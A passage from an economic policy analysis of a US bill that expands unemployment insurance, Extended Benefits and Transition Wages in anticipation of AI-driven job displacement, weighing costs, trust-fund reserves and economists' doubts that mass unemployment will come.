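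Suppose a worker earning $1,000 a week is unemployed for 78 weeks, then takes a job at $750 a week and stays there for 15 years. Under the bill, with Extended Benefits at their highest level, benefits could replace $58,500 of the $78,000 in wages lost during unemployment, but none of the $195,000 lost over the following 15 years.

The strongest reply is that workers need UI during structural change even if it doesn't solve it. Every worker whose occupation disappears first goes through a period with no wages. Retraining, moving to another city or waiting for a suitable vacancy all require an income, and UI is the only programme already in every state that can pay one. Congress's nine expansions also support this view. Lawmakers kept choosing UI because they had no better way to get money to unemployed people.

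UI can also stop a structural shock from becoming a general slump. If 5 million people lost their pay in a year and cut their spending, restaurants, shops and builders would cut jobs that AI had not affected, including some that displaced office workers might otherwise take. Benefits would help preserve those jobs, although they would not restore the lost office jobs.

Monroe would accept much of this. She calls for longer benefits, higher payments and easier eligibility, and objects only to treating them as sufficient. The remaining disagreement depends on how many displaced workers could find comparable jobs within a year or so. If most could, the bill's regular benefits and extra weeks would cover most of their losses. Otherwise, the worker in the example is typical, and policies that raise pay in the next job, such as wage insurance or well-chosen training, would matter more than a 79th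 week of benefits.

The bill moves partway towards Monroe's position by adding Transition Wages. Wyden also accepts the general point, saying in the Senate Finance Committee release that these were "not the only policy changes that are needed" to protect workers from disruption.

### If mass displacement never comes

Many economists and business people doubt that AI will cause mass unemployment. Employers take years to reorganise work around a new technology. AI usually takes over only some of the tasks in a job, and lower costs can increase demand for what the remaining workers produce. In October 2025, Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of US occupations had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did in the early years of computers and the internet.

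Recent data give this view some support. Claims are at a 57-year low, and employers' announced hiring plans are up 36 per cent this year, according to Blumenfeld. Rainey quotes Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who argues that the economy cannot create many new jobs because most people who want one already have one. In a shrinking labour force, AI could do work that employers would otherwise struggle to find people for.

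Wage growth does not fit that account well. Hourly wages rose by 3 per cent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 per cent, and employers desperate for workers would normally have to offer more. Low claims are also a poor guide to the future, since they were low in the first week of March 2020 too. The evidence so far favours the doubters, but it covers a period when AI was less capable than it is now and is little help in predicting what employers will do in the next recession.

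If they are right, better triggers for Extended Benefits would cost very little while unemployment stayed low, and would protect workers if it rose. Transition Wages would also be cheap if few workers could show that AI had taken their jobs, though agencies would still have to set up the programme and keep staff who knew its rules.

With or without AI, the higher regular benefits would cost about $20 billion a year by the earlier rough estimates, and the Jobseeker Allowance would cost about $13 billion a year if one in five eligible people drew it. Supporters would have to justify this spending by ordinary job losses, and they have a reasonable case. Even in a very good labour market, people file 194,000 initial claims a week, or about 10 million a year, which is as many as the largest of the three scenarios would add.

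Michael Ryan, a personal finance writer quoted by Blake, says that "AI doesn't have to cause mass unemployment to create a financial crisis" for an individual worker. Someone whose skills lose their value when unemployment is 4 per cent still has to pay rent, just as someone laid off in a slump does.

Without a wave of layoffs on the way, Congress would have little reason to make all 53 programmes change their laws by January 2028. It could phase in the changes as trust funds grew. But covering benefits 50% larger would take nearly $38 billion more in reserves. Saving that much would take about ten years at this year's projected surplus of $3.7 billion, so states would also have to raise taxes while unemployment was low.
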